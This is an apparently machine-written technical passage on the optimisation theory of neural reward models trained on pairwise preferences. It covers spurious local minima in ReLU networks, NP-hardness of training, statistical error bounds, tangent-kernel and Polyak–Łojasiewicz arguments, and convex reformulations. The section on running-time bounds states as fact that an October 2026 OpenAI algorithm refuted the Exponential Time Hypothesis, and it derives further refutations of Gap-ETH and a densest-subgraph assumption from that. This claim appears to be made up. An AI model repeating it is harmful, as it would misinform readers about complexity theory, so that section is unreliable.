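1. Set the network to reproduce the best linear fit, with biases large enough that every hidden unit has a positive input on every example. A ReLU passes positive inputs through unchanged, so the network remains linear on the data after any small change. No small change can then beat the best linear fit.
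2. Choose other parameters so that some units switch off on part of the data. The resulting kinks let the network bend towards the data and reach a lower loss.

A small example shows that the idea also works for pairwise choices and the logistic loss. Suppose a prompt has three responses, with lengths x = 0, 1 and 2. People compare the middle one with each of the others four times, and choose it 3 times out of 4 in both cases. A linear reward wx that favours the middle response over the short one has to favour the long response over the middle one. The best linear fit is w = 0, with a mean loss of 0.693. Two ReLUs can do better:

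r(x) = log 3 · ReLU(x) − 2 log 3 · ReLU(x − 1)

This gives the three responses rewards of 0, 1.099 and 0, so it predicts 75% for each comparison. The loss is 0.562, the lowest possible for 3-to-1 splits.

If the same network starts with both input weights at 0 and both biases and output weights at 1, each hidden unit has an input of 1 for every response. These inputs stay positive after any sufficiently small change to the parameters, so the reward stays linear in x and the loss is at least 0.693. The starting point is therefore a local minimum, with a loss 0.131 higher than that of the best fit. The gradient there is zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, so neither check distinguishes it from the best fit.

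Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019), in *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, prove a general version. For any continuous loss and every local minimum of the linear model, a ReLU network of any depth has a local minimum that matches it on the training data. Their proof uses only the network's outputs on the training inputs, so it also applies to a loss on pairs. It requires the linear model to have a finite best fit, which does not exist when a linear reward predicts every choice perfectly.

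A simpler bad minimum, which doesn't require a linear fit, occurs when every hidden unit's bias is so negative that the unit is off for all training responses. The reward is then the same for all of those responses, and stays so under small changes to the parameters.

| Result | Network | Loss | Covers logistic loss on pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auer and colleagues | One neuron | Bounded, such as squared loss after a logistic function | No |
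| Yun and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU-like | Squared | No |
| Goldblum and colleagues | Any depth, ReLU | Any continuous loss | Yes, if a finite linear fit exists |

Similarly, He, Wang and Tao (2020) prove in *Piecewise linear activations substantially shape the loss surfaces of neural networks* that networks with activations made of straight pieces have infinitely many bad local minima. Their result covers most common losses, including cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers usually minimise.

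Many recent language models, including Llama, use smooth activations, which are not exactly linear on any interval. Yun and colleagues do give a small dataset with a bad local minimum for several smooth activations, but again with squared loss. So none of these constructions proves that the loss has bad local minima when a current language model is fine-tuned on preferences.

The logistic loss limits where training can get stuck. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Loss Surface of Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, note that a network trained with this loss has no local minimum at finite parameters where it classifies every example correctly. As with separable data and fixed features, scaling up the head's weights would lower the loss further. At any finite stationary point, therefore, at least one training pair must have a margin of zero or less. If the network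 can order every pair correctly, such a point is either a saddle or a bad local minimum.

### Whether training ends up there

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that ordinary gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. They generated targets with a network of k ReLUs whose weight vectors were perpendicular and of length one. Using squared loss and normally distributed inputs, they then trained a network of the same size on these targets, so a perfect fit always existed.

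For each network size k up to 20, they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points. When a run stopped at a high loss, they used arithmetic with guaranteed precision to check that the gradient was tiny and the curvature clearly positive in every direction. These checks, together with a bound on how fast the curvature can change, prove that a local minimum lies nearby. They found high-loss local minima for every k from 6 to 20, and runs on larger networks got stuck more often.

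Bad minima became much rarer when the trained network had one more neuron than the target network, and no run ended in one when it had two more. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) explains part of this by proving that adding one or two neurons turns certain families of these minima into saddles. Extra width is also central to several conditions under which theorists have restored guarantees.

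Goldblum and colleagues tested larger networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a linear classifier and initialized a multilayer network to imitate it. Training the network further lowered its loss from 1.5702 to 1.5699. With the usual initialization, the same network reached 0.0061. When they raised all the initial biases by 20, training ended at a loss of 2.33, slightly worse than the 2.30 that comes from giving all ten classes equal probability.

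Goldblum and colleagues conclude that bad minima are easy to find with poorly chosen settings, and that networks usually avoid them because practitioners have tuned starting values and optimisers over many years. The bad minima were also much sharper, which may help explain why training seldom lands in them. The largest curvature was about 113,600 where the network imitated the linear classifier and 24 at the usual solution. These results come from image classifiers, so they don't show how often reward models get stuck. Still, a developer has reason to compare a jointly trained model with the best linear fit on the original features, because a model with the same loss as that fit may have stopped at an inherited minimum.

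### What NP-hardness implies

The parameter space of a ReLU network is divided into cells, and within a cell, each unit's on/off state for each training example is fixed. With one hidden layer, the network's output inside a cell is linear in the products of output weights and input weights. A convex loss is therefore convex in those products, and He and colleagues prove for regression that every local minimum inside a cell has the lowest loss in that cell. In the three-response example, the bad minimum is the lowest point in the cell where both units are always on. The remaining difficulty is finding the cell that contains the global minimum.

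Checking all the cells is practical only for tiny networks. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, report that the best exact algorithm for convex losses takes time proportional to 2ᵏnᵈᵏ times a polynomial factor, for k hidden units, n examples and d inputs. With four hidden units, 100 examples and two inputs, 2ᵏnᵈᵏ is already 1.6 × 10¹⁷.

Complexity theory suggests that no algorithm can avoid this growth on every dataset. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, which would mean that P equals NP.

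*Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2020) proves that minimising the squared loss is NP-hard even for a single ReLU. If a single ReLU can fit the data perfectly, linear programming can find that fit quickly, but with two or more ReLUs, finding a perfect fit is NP-hard even when one exists.

Those proofs use inputs of growing dimension. Froese and Hertrich show that training remains NP-hard with two-dimensional inputs if the number of hidden units can grow. They start from a logic puzzle that requires exactly one true variable in each group of three, and translate it into points in the plane with target values. To fit these points exactly, the network must form flat-topped ridges, each built from four ReLUs. Each ridge can lie at only a few angles, and its angle encodes a choice in the puzzle. An exact fit exists if and only if the puzzle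 has a solution.

Their theorem probably extends to pairwise choices, although it assumes a loss that is zero only for an exact fit and the logistic loss is never zero. When people split 3 to 1 over a pair, the logistic loss for that pair is lowest only if the margin is exactly log 3. We could give each option an exact target reward by comparing every option with one common reference option and choosing the splits suitably. Reaching the lowest possible loss would then require the same exact fit as in the puzzle.

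If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method can find the best fit for these networks on every dataset. A developer who trains features thus can't have a general procedure like the one for fixed features, which reaches the minimum and certifies it whatever people chose. The theorems leave a good deal open, however:

- They concern the worst case. The proofs construct datasets that encode other hard problems, and real preference data have no reason to do that.
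- They concern the lowest training loss. A reward model can predict new choices well without reaching it.
- They allow approximate solutions. When a perfect fit has zero loss, getting within any constant factor of the minimum is as hard as finding it, but getting within a fixed amount may be easier. For bounded weights and a fixed number of units, Goel and colleagues give an algorithm that gets within any chosen error in polynomial time, although its running time grows exponentially as the error shrinks.
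- They concern small networks. Froese and Hertrich note that a network with at least as many hidden units as examples can fit any targets exactly, and *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding such a fit in a sufficiently wide network.

A non-convex loss can still be easy to minimise. The loss for the reward u · v · x is non-convex in u and v, but we can minimise it by fitting the product u · v as a single weight and then splitting that weight into two factors.

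### Running-time bounds after October 2026

Some papers also estimate how long training must take, relying on stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP. The best known is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula whose clauses contain three variables each.

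Under this assumption, *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (2021) shows that training a single ReLU on n examples with d inputs takes time at least n raised to a power proportional to d. Froese and Hertrich prove a similar bound for fitting data exactly with four ReLUs.

The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2 to the power O(n log log n/√log n), apart from a polynomial factor. This is less than exponential, because the exponent grows more slowly than n. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, on the blog Computational Complexity, cautions that the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true. The lower bounds on training time that relied on the hypothesis are no longer proven, but nobody has shown that faster training algorithms exist.

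The same is true of Goel and colleagues' time bounds. One of them assumes Gap-ETH, a variant of the exponential time hypothesis which says that even telling satisfiable formulas from those that are far from satisfiable takes exponential time. A faster algorithm for deciding satisfiability could also make this distinction, so if the exponential time hypothesis is false, Gap-ETH is false too.

The other assumes that it takes exponential time to approximate the densest group of a given size in a graph where each vertex has few connections. We can write that problem as a 3-SAT formula with a number of variables proportional to the number of vertices, so the new algorithm refutes this assumption too.

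The NP-hardness theorems don't depend on any of these hypotheses. Their proofs translate known hard problems into training problems, and those translations remain valid. The new algorithm is still far slower than polynomial time, and Fortnow wrote in November that P versus NP remained unsolved.

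## What can be proved when features are trained

With fixed features, there is a statistical guarantee that the weights with the lowest loss are close to the true weights, given enough choices. There is also a computational guarantee that training reaches the lowest loss. Both guarantees need new proofs when the features are trained, and most theorems establish one and assume the other.

### An error bound for nonlinear rewards

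Zhu and colleagues extend their bound for linear rewards to any reward that is a smooth function of its parameters θ. They assume that, for all allowed parameters, no reward exceeds α₀ in absolute value, the reward's gradient with respect to θ is no longer than α₁, and no eigenvalue of its Hessian exceeds α₂ in absolute value. A linear reward has α₂ = 0. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ\*‖ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + (λ + α₂/γ + α₁α₂B)B²)

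The number of all trained parameters is d, B is an upper bound on the length of θ, and γ is again the lower bound on the logistic loss's curvature, now for margins up to 2α₀. The left-hand side measures the error as before, except that the gradients of the margins at θ\* replace the feature differences.

More choices shrink the first term under the root but not the terms with α₂. The α₂ terms come from the second part of the Hessian, where the curvature of the margins can subtract up to 2α₂ from the curvature of the mean loss, however many choices there are. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to get an error that goes to zero when α₂ is positive.

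The leftover error is often too large for the bound to be useful. Two allowed parameter vectors are never more than 2B apart, so with λ = 0 the squared error is at most 16α₁²B² even without the bound. In the proof, the α₂/γ term alone contributes 8α₂B²/γ, so the bound is informative only if α₂ is below 2γα₁². That limit is 0.21α₁² for rewards between −1 and 1, and 0.00009α₁² for rewards between −5 and 5.

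No proof could remove the leftover error for every network, because different parameters can give the same rewards. In the refitted 3-of-4 example, the reward is u · v · x. If the true parameters are (1.048, 1.048) and training returns (−1.048, −1.048), every prediction is correct, but the error on the left-hand side of the bound is 4 log 3, or about 4.39. Zhu and colleagues also require the parameters to sum to zero, but flipping every sign keeps a zero sum at zero. For a bound to shrink to zero, it would have to measure errors in the rewards or treat equivalent parameters as the same.

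The true parameters at least minimise the expected loss, which is the average loss over unlimited data. Zhu and colleagues show this by splitting the expected loss into two parts. The first is the entropy of people's choices, which doesn't depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, which is never negative and is zero at the true parameters. In the 3-of-4 example, the entropy is 0.562, which is the minimum loss, and predicting 50% adds a divergence of 0.131. The argument works for any reward function, but other parameters may also reach the minimum, and training may not find any parameters that do.

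The proof of the error bound requires only that the training loss be no higher at the fitted parameters than at the true ones, so the fit need not be a global minimum. A large network can meet this condition by fitting the noise in the choices, but then d is large too. With the million parameters and 8,000 pairs in *OR Else*, d/n is 125, so even the first term of the bound is too large to be useful.

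### Rates for deep reward models

Two other results measure errors in predictions or rewards, so equivalent parameters do no harm. Sun and colleagues assume a known, fixed embedding that turns each prompt and response into d numbers, and study a multilayer network on top of it. The true reward must be smooth, with β roughly the number of derivatives it has. A second constant α, between 0 and 1, is larger when near-certain choices are rarer. Apart from logarithms and the network's depth, the error in the predicted probabilities, measured by a truncated KL divergence, shrinks like

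n^(−(1 + α)β/((1 + α)β + d))

Suppose β = 2 and α = 0. With two features, the error falls like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many choices. With 2,048 features, halving it takes 2¹⁰²⁵ times as many, a factor with 309 digits. Real hidden states may vary along far fewer directions, which could improve the rate, but the theorem doesn't take that possibility into account.

An error in the choice probability p becomes an error about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the reward difference. The factor is 4 for an evenly matched pair and 101 for one that people decide 99 to 1. Sun and colleagues conclude that the responses being compared should have fairly similar rewards.

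In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) bound the regret, which is the average reward lost by picking the option with the highest fitted reward. They assume a bounded, smooth reward and a per-example loss that is strictly convex in the margin. This convexity still matters for the statistics because it implies that a small excess loss means a small error in the rewards.

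They also assume that people usually have clear preferences. The share of prompts on which the best option's winning probability is within t of one half must be at most a constant times t^(α/(1 − α)). This α is a different constant from the one in Sun and colleagues' theorem, and larger values mean clearer preferences. The regret then shrinks like

N^(−β/((d + 2β)(3 − 2α)))

for N comparisons, again apart from logarithms. With β = 2 and ten input dimensions, halving the regret takes about two million times as many comparisons when α is near 0, but only 128 times as many when α is near 1.

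The theorem fits language models poorly because it assumes a finite set of options and requires comparisons that link all of them well. The second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix of comparison frequencies measures how well the options are linked, and the error bound is divided by this eigenvalue. For K options the eigenvalue is at most 2/(K − 1), so a million possible responses would make the bound at least about 500,000 times larger.

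The prescribed networks are also very large. For 16,384 comparisons, β = 2 and ten dimensions, the formulas give a width of 1,026,000 and a depth of 48,384. In simulations with that much data, Luo and colleagues tried widths up to 4,096 and depths up to 13. Regret fell and then rose as the networks grew, and a wide range of sizes performed almost equally well.

Neither result shows that training succeeds. Luo and colleagues define their estimator as the network with the highest likelihood and do not analyse optimisation. Sun and colleagues allow an optimisation gap, but it must shrink as fast as their error bound.

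### Deep linear networks

Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, prove that every local minimum of a deep linear network is global if the loss is convex and differentiable and no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. The logistic loss meets the first condition, and a reward model always meets the second because it has a single output.

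With two layers, let the reward be u · Vx, where the matrix V produces the hidden features and u holds the head's weights. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the combined weights, uV. The loss is convex in uV, so any local minimum where g = 0 is global.

- If u is not zero, the derivative with respect to V can vanish only if g = 0.
- If u is zero, every reward is zero and small changes to V don't affect the loss. The points with slightly different V are then local minima too. At each of them the derivative with respect to u, which is Vg, has to vanish, and this can hold for all nearby V only if g = 0.

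A developer can use the same idea as a test by multiplying the layers together and computing the gradient of the resulting linear reward. Yun and colleagues give an efficient test of this kind for deep linear networks in general.

Laurent and von Brecht also show that the result can fail when the loss is not differentiable. The loss in their counterexample has a corner where the network's output is zero. The hinge loss avoids this problem in a reward model. A bad local minimum could occur only where all rewards are zero, so all margins are zero too, and the hinge loss has its corner at a margin of 1. *Depth creates no more spurious local minima* (2019) proves a similar theorem for differentiable losses and mentions a smooth approximation to the hinge loss.

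A ridge penalty is more harmful. *The loss surface of deep linear networks* (2018) notes that almost all results of this kind assume no penalty, and with three layers a penalty can create a bad local minimum. An example is the reward u · v · w · x on the 3-of-4 data with a penalty of (λ/2)(u² + v² + w²). Near zero the data term changes only in proportion to the product uvw, which is much smaller than the penalty, so the origin is a local minimum for every positive λ. With λ = 0.01 its loss is 0.693, while setting all three parameters to 1.032 gives 0.578. However, gradient descent with small steps from equal positive parameters converges to the origin only if they start below 0.04.

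The hidden features of a deep linear network change when its layers are trained jointly, but the reward stays linear in the original inputs. The network therefore can't represent any preference that a single layer of weights couldn't.

### Low-rank rewards for many users

Linear feature learning is more useful when many people have different tastes. Give each user a separate weight vector and stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix W. The loss is convex in W, but with only a few choices per user, the fit is poor. A low-rank model assumes that all users draw on the same k directions of taste:

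W = AQ

Each row of Q is a shared direction, and each row of A describes how much one user cares about each direction. For an option with features φ, the k numbers Qφ act as learned features. The margin contains products of entries of A and Q, so the loss isn't jointly convex in A and Q.

Limiting the rank of W directly isn't a convex constraint either. The 2 × 2 matrices with diagonals (1, 0) and (0, 1) and zeros elsewhere both have rank 1, but their average has rank 2. The standard relaxation penalises the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which is 1 for both matrices and their average. The nuclear norm is convex, so adding λ times it to the loss keeps the objective convex in W. Dohyung Park and colleagues showed in 2015 that a convex method of this kind generalises well once each user has made on the order of k log² d comparisons among d items.

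The factored problem is closely related and takes less memory. The nuclear norm of W equals the smallest value of (|A|² + |Q|²)/2 over all ways of writing W as AQ, provided k is large enough. An ordinary ridge penalty on the two factors therefore acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product.

This gives a way to certify a global minimum of a non-convex problem. If training has reached a stationary point of the penalised, factored loss, and the matrix of derivatives of the unpenalised loss with respect to W has no singular value above λ there, the fit is a global minimum. In the refitted 3-of-4 example, the largest singular value at the origin is 0.25, which is why the origin became the best fit once λ reached 0.25.

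A local minimum always passes the test if it leaves one of the k directions unused, meaning that the matching column of A and row of Q are zero. If the singular value exceeded λ, making those entries slightly nonzero could lower the loss. A developer can therefore choose a large k and check whether the fit leaves any direction unused.

Without a spare direction, the known guarantees need stronger assumptions. One well-known type requires the loss's curvature to vary by a factor of at most about 1.5 over low-rank matrices. The logistic loss's curvature, p(1 − p), by itself varies by more than that once margins exceed 1.32, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 79%. With only a few choices per user, some low-rank changes to W also leave the predictions for all recorded choices unchanged, so the curvature in those directions is zero.

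### Very wide networks

A nonlinear network can be close to linear in its parameters near its starting point θ₀:

r(θ; x) ≈ r(θ₀; x) + ∇r(θ₀; x) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇r(θ₀; x) is a fixed list of features, with one entry per parameter. If the approximation holds throughout training, the margin is a linear function of θ plus a constant, so the loss is convex in θ. The inner product of two options' gradients is called the neural tangent kernel. Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that, as the width goes to infinity with suitable random starting weights, the kernel stops changing during training.

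Zhu and colleagues' constants α₁ and α₂ help to explain this. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)|θ − θ₀|² to the mean loss pulls the parameters towards their starting values, θ₀. The curvature of the margins subtracts at most 2α₂ from the curvature of the mean loss, so the penalised loss is convex if λ is at least 2α₂. The gradient of the mean loss has length at most 2α₁, so the minimum of the penalised loss lies within 2α₁/λ of the start, and no margin changes by more than 4α₁²/λ. With λ = 2α₂, this limit is 2α₁²/α₂. In a network of width m with the usual scaling, α₂ shrinks like 1/√m while α₁ stays about the same, so the limit grows like √m. A very wide network can therefore fit the choices without leaving a region where its penalised loss is convex.

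The starting point can have the same effect as width. For the reward u · v · x on the 3-of-4 data, the ridge penalty of 0.75 that made the loss convex also left the model with no preference. If the same penalty is centred on a feature map of v = 10 and a head of u = 0 instead of on zero, the model can predict 74.2%, close to the observed 75%. Without any penalty, gradient descent with small steps from that start changes v only from 10 to 10.0006. From v = 0.1 and u = 0, it increases v about tenfold, to 1.05.

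*Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) applies the wide regime to preferences. In a dueling bandit, an algorithm tries to find the best option by repeatedly picking two and observing which one a person prefers. The paper fits a ReLU network with the logistic loss and a penalty for moving away from the starting parameters. Its theorem bounds the error in the estimated reward difference between any two options. As with fixed features, the bound is larger for pairs that earlier comparisons cover poorly.

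The bound includes the error of the linear approximation, which after t comparisons is proportional to

m^(−1/6) √(log m) (t/λ)^(4/3)

Ignoring the logarithm, the width has to grow like t⁸ to keep this error constant, so twice as many comparisons need a network 256 times as wide. The theorem requires a smaller error, of order 1/T over T comparisons, so the width must grow like T¹⁴. For 100 comparisons, that means a width of order 10²⁸, leaving out constants.

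The experiments use networks with two hidden layers of width 50 and recompute the gradient features as the network changes, whereas the theory keeps them fixed. The neural methods beat linear ones on two simulated nonlinear rewards, but the theorem doesn't account for this because it requires much wider networks. The proof also assumes that training reaches a point of zero gradient, while each round of training in the experiments takes 50 gradient steps. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) still relies on the same tangent-kernel assumptions.

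### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

The stopping certificate for strongly convex losses bounds the gap to the minimum by |g|²/(2μ), where g is the gradient. A loss L satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition if it obeys the same inequality, whether or not it is convex:

|∇L|² ≥ 2μ(L − min L)

Under this condition, every point of zero gradient is a global minimum, and if the curvature is bounded, gradient descent converges at a geometric rate, as it does on strongly convex losses. The condition needs to hold only in the region that gradient descent passes through during training.

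For a network, the condition depends on the tangent kernel. Let κ be the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix whose entries are the inner products ∇mᵢ · ∇mⱼ of the margins' gradients. For the total loss,

|∇L|² ≥ κ(ℓ′(m₁)² + … + ℓ′(mₙ)²)

With the squared loss (m − 1)², the right-hand side is 4κL, so the condition holds with μ = 2κ. With the logistic loss, the squared slope shrinks faster than the loss. It is about 1% of the loss when the model gives an observed choice a probability of 99%, and 0.01% at 99.99%. No fixed μ works as the loss approaches zero, so the geometric rate is lost, although the gradient still can't vanish while κ is positive.

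If two people disagree about the same pair, κ is zero because the gradients of the two margins are exact opposites. Pooling the votes on each pair avoids this. On the pooled 3-of-4 data, the squared gradient for u · v · x is (u² + v²)(σ(uv) − ¾)². When training starts from u = 0 and v = 10, the condition holds along the whole path with μ = 18.75. When it starts from u = 0 and v = 0.1, the condition holds with μ of about 0.0019. This guarantee is 10,000 times weaker, but it still holds when the feature map changes tenfold, while the linear approximation does not.

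A positive κ requires at least as many parameters as compared pairs, and a network that keeps κ positive can typically fit every choice. The training loss of such a network gives a simpler check on how close it is to the global minimum, without a theorem about the landscape. Because the logistic loss is never negative, a mean training loss of 0.01 is at most 0.01 above that minimum. The drawback is that such a model has usually fitted the noise as well.

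### Infinitely many hidden units

For a network with one hidden layer, the loss is also convex in the distribution of the hidden units' parameters, in the limit of infinitely many units. If we divide the network's reward by the number of hidden units, it becomes an average over the units. As that number goes to infinity, we can describe the network by the distribution of its units' output weights a, input weights v and biases b. The reward is the average of a · h(v · x + b) under that distribution, where h is the activation function, so the reward is linear in the distribution and the loss is convex.

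This is consistent with the argument that reordering units makes the loss non-convex. Averaging the parameters of two networks merges their units and can destroy what each had learned, whereas mixing their distributions combines half of each network's units without merging them, which averages the networks' rewards. In the example where people dislike responses that are too long or too short, swapping the two input weights leaves the distribution unchanged, so mixing the two arrangements changes nothing.

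Convexity in the distribution doesn't by itself make gradient descent succeed, because gradient descent moves units gradually through parameter space and can't transfer weight directly from one kind of unit to a distant one. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach proved in 2018 that, for certain activations and convex losses, if training converges, its limit is a global minimum, provided the starting distribution covers all directions. The starting distribution in the three-response example with the bad minimum doesn't cover all directions, since both hidden units start with identical parameters.

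The theorem doesn't give a sufficient number of units or a bound on the training time. Adding the most useful unit at each step is an alternative that does follow the convex geometry, but finding that unit can be a hard non-convex problem. Some two-layer networks also have finite convex reformulations.

### Whether fine-tuned language models meet the conditions

| Route | Do the features change? | Limitation for a fine-tuned language model |
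|---|---|---|
| Deep linear network | Yes, but the reward stays linear in the inputs | Transformers are nonlinear |
| Low-rank rewards | Yes, as linear combinations of given features | Applies only on top of frozen hidden states |
| Tangent kernel | Hardly | Depends on the starting point and the task |
| Polyak–Łojasiewicz | They can | Requires a bound on κ throughout training |
| Infinite width | Yes | Covers one hidden layer, with no bound on width or time |

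Researchers have tested the tangent kernel most directly on language models. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) define kernel behaviour as training in which each step changes the output almost linearly and the gradient features stay close to their values before fine-tuning. They studied two versions of 14 language tasks, mostly text classification. One version adds a new classification head to the model. The other uses a prompt to turn the task into filling in a missing word, such as "great" or "terrible" after a film review. The kernel performed well only with prompts, and in those cases it often described the course of training too.

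Their theory suggests a reason. It assumes that as the pretrained model gets wider, the slope of the loss with respect to the output goes to zero even before fine-tuning, meaning the model can already solve the task. Malladi and colleagues point out that a randomly initialised head can't meet this condition. Reward models usually have such a head. If the head initially gives every response a reward of zero, the slope for each pair is −0.5, however wide the model is.

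Disagreement between people causes a further problem. When people split 3 to 1 on a pair, the loss has a slope of −0.25 on each majority choice and −0.75 on each minority choice, even with the true rewards. A reward model that compares the probabilities of "good" and "bad" after a prompt would come closer to the theory, but it wouldn't remove this noise.

The optimiser also matters. Developers often use Adam, and Malladi and colleagues derive a separate kernel for it that covers only the early stage of training. They cite concurrent work that finds no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

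*Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) states that experiments support the linear approximation for pretrained language models, while *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) limits the claim to specific conditions on prompts and the scale of training. The narrower claim is better supported, because Malladi and colleagues' own results include tasks where the approximation fails.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, 2026) try to enforce linearity by penalizing distance from the pretrained parameters. They prove that the penalty limits how far the parameters move, and they bound the gap between the fine-tuned model's predictions and those of its linear approximation. The bound grows with training time even at a fixed penalty strength, and too strong a penalty can hurt performance. The proofs assume squared loss, so they don't directly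 cover a reward model trained with the logistic loss.

After training, a developer can test whether a particular reward model has left the linear regime. For each held-out pair, the developer takes the dot product of the margin's gradient at the starting parameters and the total change in the parameters, then compares it with the actual change in the margin. If the two differ widely, the model has left that regime and the tangent-kernel guarantees don't apply to it.

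## Keeping the problem convex

A developer who wants the full guarantee can fix the feature map and train only parameters in which the margin is linear. The features must then be useful before training starts. The simplest option is a linear head on a language model's hidden states. A kernel adds nonlinear features, but the computing resources it needs grow with the square of the number of choices. A convex reformulation can train a small ReLU network to its global minimum, but the exact version is far too large to solve for realistic data.

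### A linear head on frozen features

With a linear head, the main decision left is which hidden states to use. Developers usually use the last layer's, which may not be the best. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fitted linear heads to Qwen3-VL, a family of models that read images and text. Each training pair consisted of a web caption and a corrupted copy of it, in which, for example, a red fence became blue. The best layer was never the last, but four layers below the top in the 2-billion-parameter model and twelve below in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models. In the 4-billion-parameter model, using the sixth layer below the top instead of the last raised accuracy from 57.5% to 63.3% on the main categories of a benchmark.

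Searching over layers preserves convexity because each layer gets its own convex fit, and there are only a few dozen layers to try. The search needs labelled choices that weren't used for fitting. Li and colleagues picked the layer using one benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, so their evidence that the heads generalise comes from other benchmarks.

At 32 billion parameters, the linear head scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, where OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 65.8%. But the head did not capture all of the network's ability to compare responses. On a third benchmark, the same frozen network averaged 64.6% when it generated a written judgement, against 59.9% with the head.

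The choice of optimiser can undo the guarantee. AdamW, the usual optimiser for neural networks, scales the gradient step for each weight by a separate factor but doesn't apply that factor to weight decay, the step that shrinks the weights. If the factor stays at M and the decay strength is λ, training stops where the loss gradient plus λw/M is zero, so the stopping point depends on M. For the loss log(1 + exp(−w)) with λ = 1, Li and colleagues calculate that training stops at w = 0.40 when M = 1 and at w = 1.04 when M = 4, although the ridge-penalised loss has only one minimum, at 0.40. A developer can avoid the problem by switching off the decay and adding the ridge penalty to the loss, because the combined gradient is then zero at the same point for every M.

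A different penalty, L1, can pick out the useful features. It adds a multiple of the weights' absolute values to the loss, is convex, and sets many weights to exactly zero. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) proves that if only k of d features matter, the best achievable squared error in the margins shrinks like k log(d/k)/n instead of d/n. With 92 useful features out of 2,048, the first rate is about seven times smaller, ignoring constants.

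On a linear head over a frozen Llama-3.2-1B, with 2,048 features, the penalty raised test accuracy on human preference data by at least three percentage points. It kept about 4.5% of the weights, or 92, with 800 choices and about 7.5% with 3,200. Sparsity may not explain the whole gain. With 2,048 features, 800 choices are almost always separable, so a ridge penalty might have helped too.

### A kernel on top of the features

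A linear head can't represent a preference for medium length if length is its only feature. A kernel can. A kernel k is a fixed function that measures how similar two feature vectors are, such as the Gaussian kernel exp(−|φ − φ′|²/(2s²)), where s sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The reward is a weighted sum of similarities to the training responses:

r(φ) = α₁k(φ, φ₁) + α₂k(φ, φ₂) + …

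The similarities don't change during training, so the margin is linear in the weights α and the loss is convex. The usual penalty is (λ/2)αᵀKα, where K is the matrix of similarities between training responses. It is convex too, because a valid kernel gives K no negative eigenvalues. Setting the gradient of the mean loss plus the penalty to zero gives the best reward in a readable form:

r(φ) = (1/(λn)) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)(k(φ, chosenᵢ) − k(φ, rejectedᵢ))

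A response earns a high reward by resembling chosen responses more than rejected ones, and the pairs that the model predicts worst count most.

Suppose people prefer a response of ideal length to one 100 words longer and to one 100 words shorter. If length is measured in hundreds of words, with s = 1 and λ = 0.1, the fitted reward gives the ideal response a 73% chance of being preferred in each comparison.

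The same fit extrapolates badly. It gives a reward of −0.48 to a response 200 words too long, but almost exactly zero to one 500 words too long, because that response resembles nothing in the data. A language model trained to earn high rewards could exploit this.

The computation also grows quickly with the number of pairs, because the fit needs a table with one row and one column for each pair. This table has 64 million entries for 8,000 pairs and 3.6 billion, or about 29 gigabytes, for 60,000. The developer must choose s by comparing separate fits on held-out data, because training s together with α would make the margin nonlinear. Other kernels work the same way, including the tangent kernel of a wide network. Gaussian-process models, which Yao and colleagues mention as a nonlinear alternative, put a probability distribution over rewards of this kind.

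### Training a small ReLU network as a convex problem

In 2020 Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen showed that training a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a ridge penalty is equivalent to a convex problem, provided the network is wide enough. Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, summarise the result and apply it to language models. The conversion has four steps:

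1. **Combine each unit's weights.** A hidden unit contributes a · ReLU(v · φ) to the reward. Doubling v and halving a changes nothing, so we can choose the scaling that makes the penalty (λ/2)(|v|² + a²) smallest. That happens when v and a have equal length, and the penalty is then λ|a||v|. One vector u = |a|v and a plus or minus sign now describe the unit, at a cost of λ|u|.
2. **List the on/off patterns.** Each unit is on for some training responses and off for the rest. Only some patterns are possible, because a flat boundary has to separate the two groups.
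3. **Fit a linear model for each pattern.** A unit contributes u · φ, with its sign, to the responses where it is on and nothing to the others. Two units with the same pattern and sign can merge by adding their vectors, which never raises the penalty because the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. Each pattern therefore needs at most two vectors, one whose output counts positively and one whose output counts negatively.
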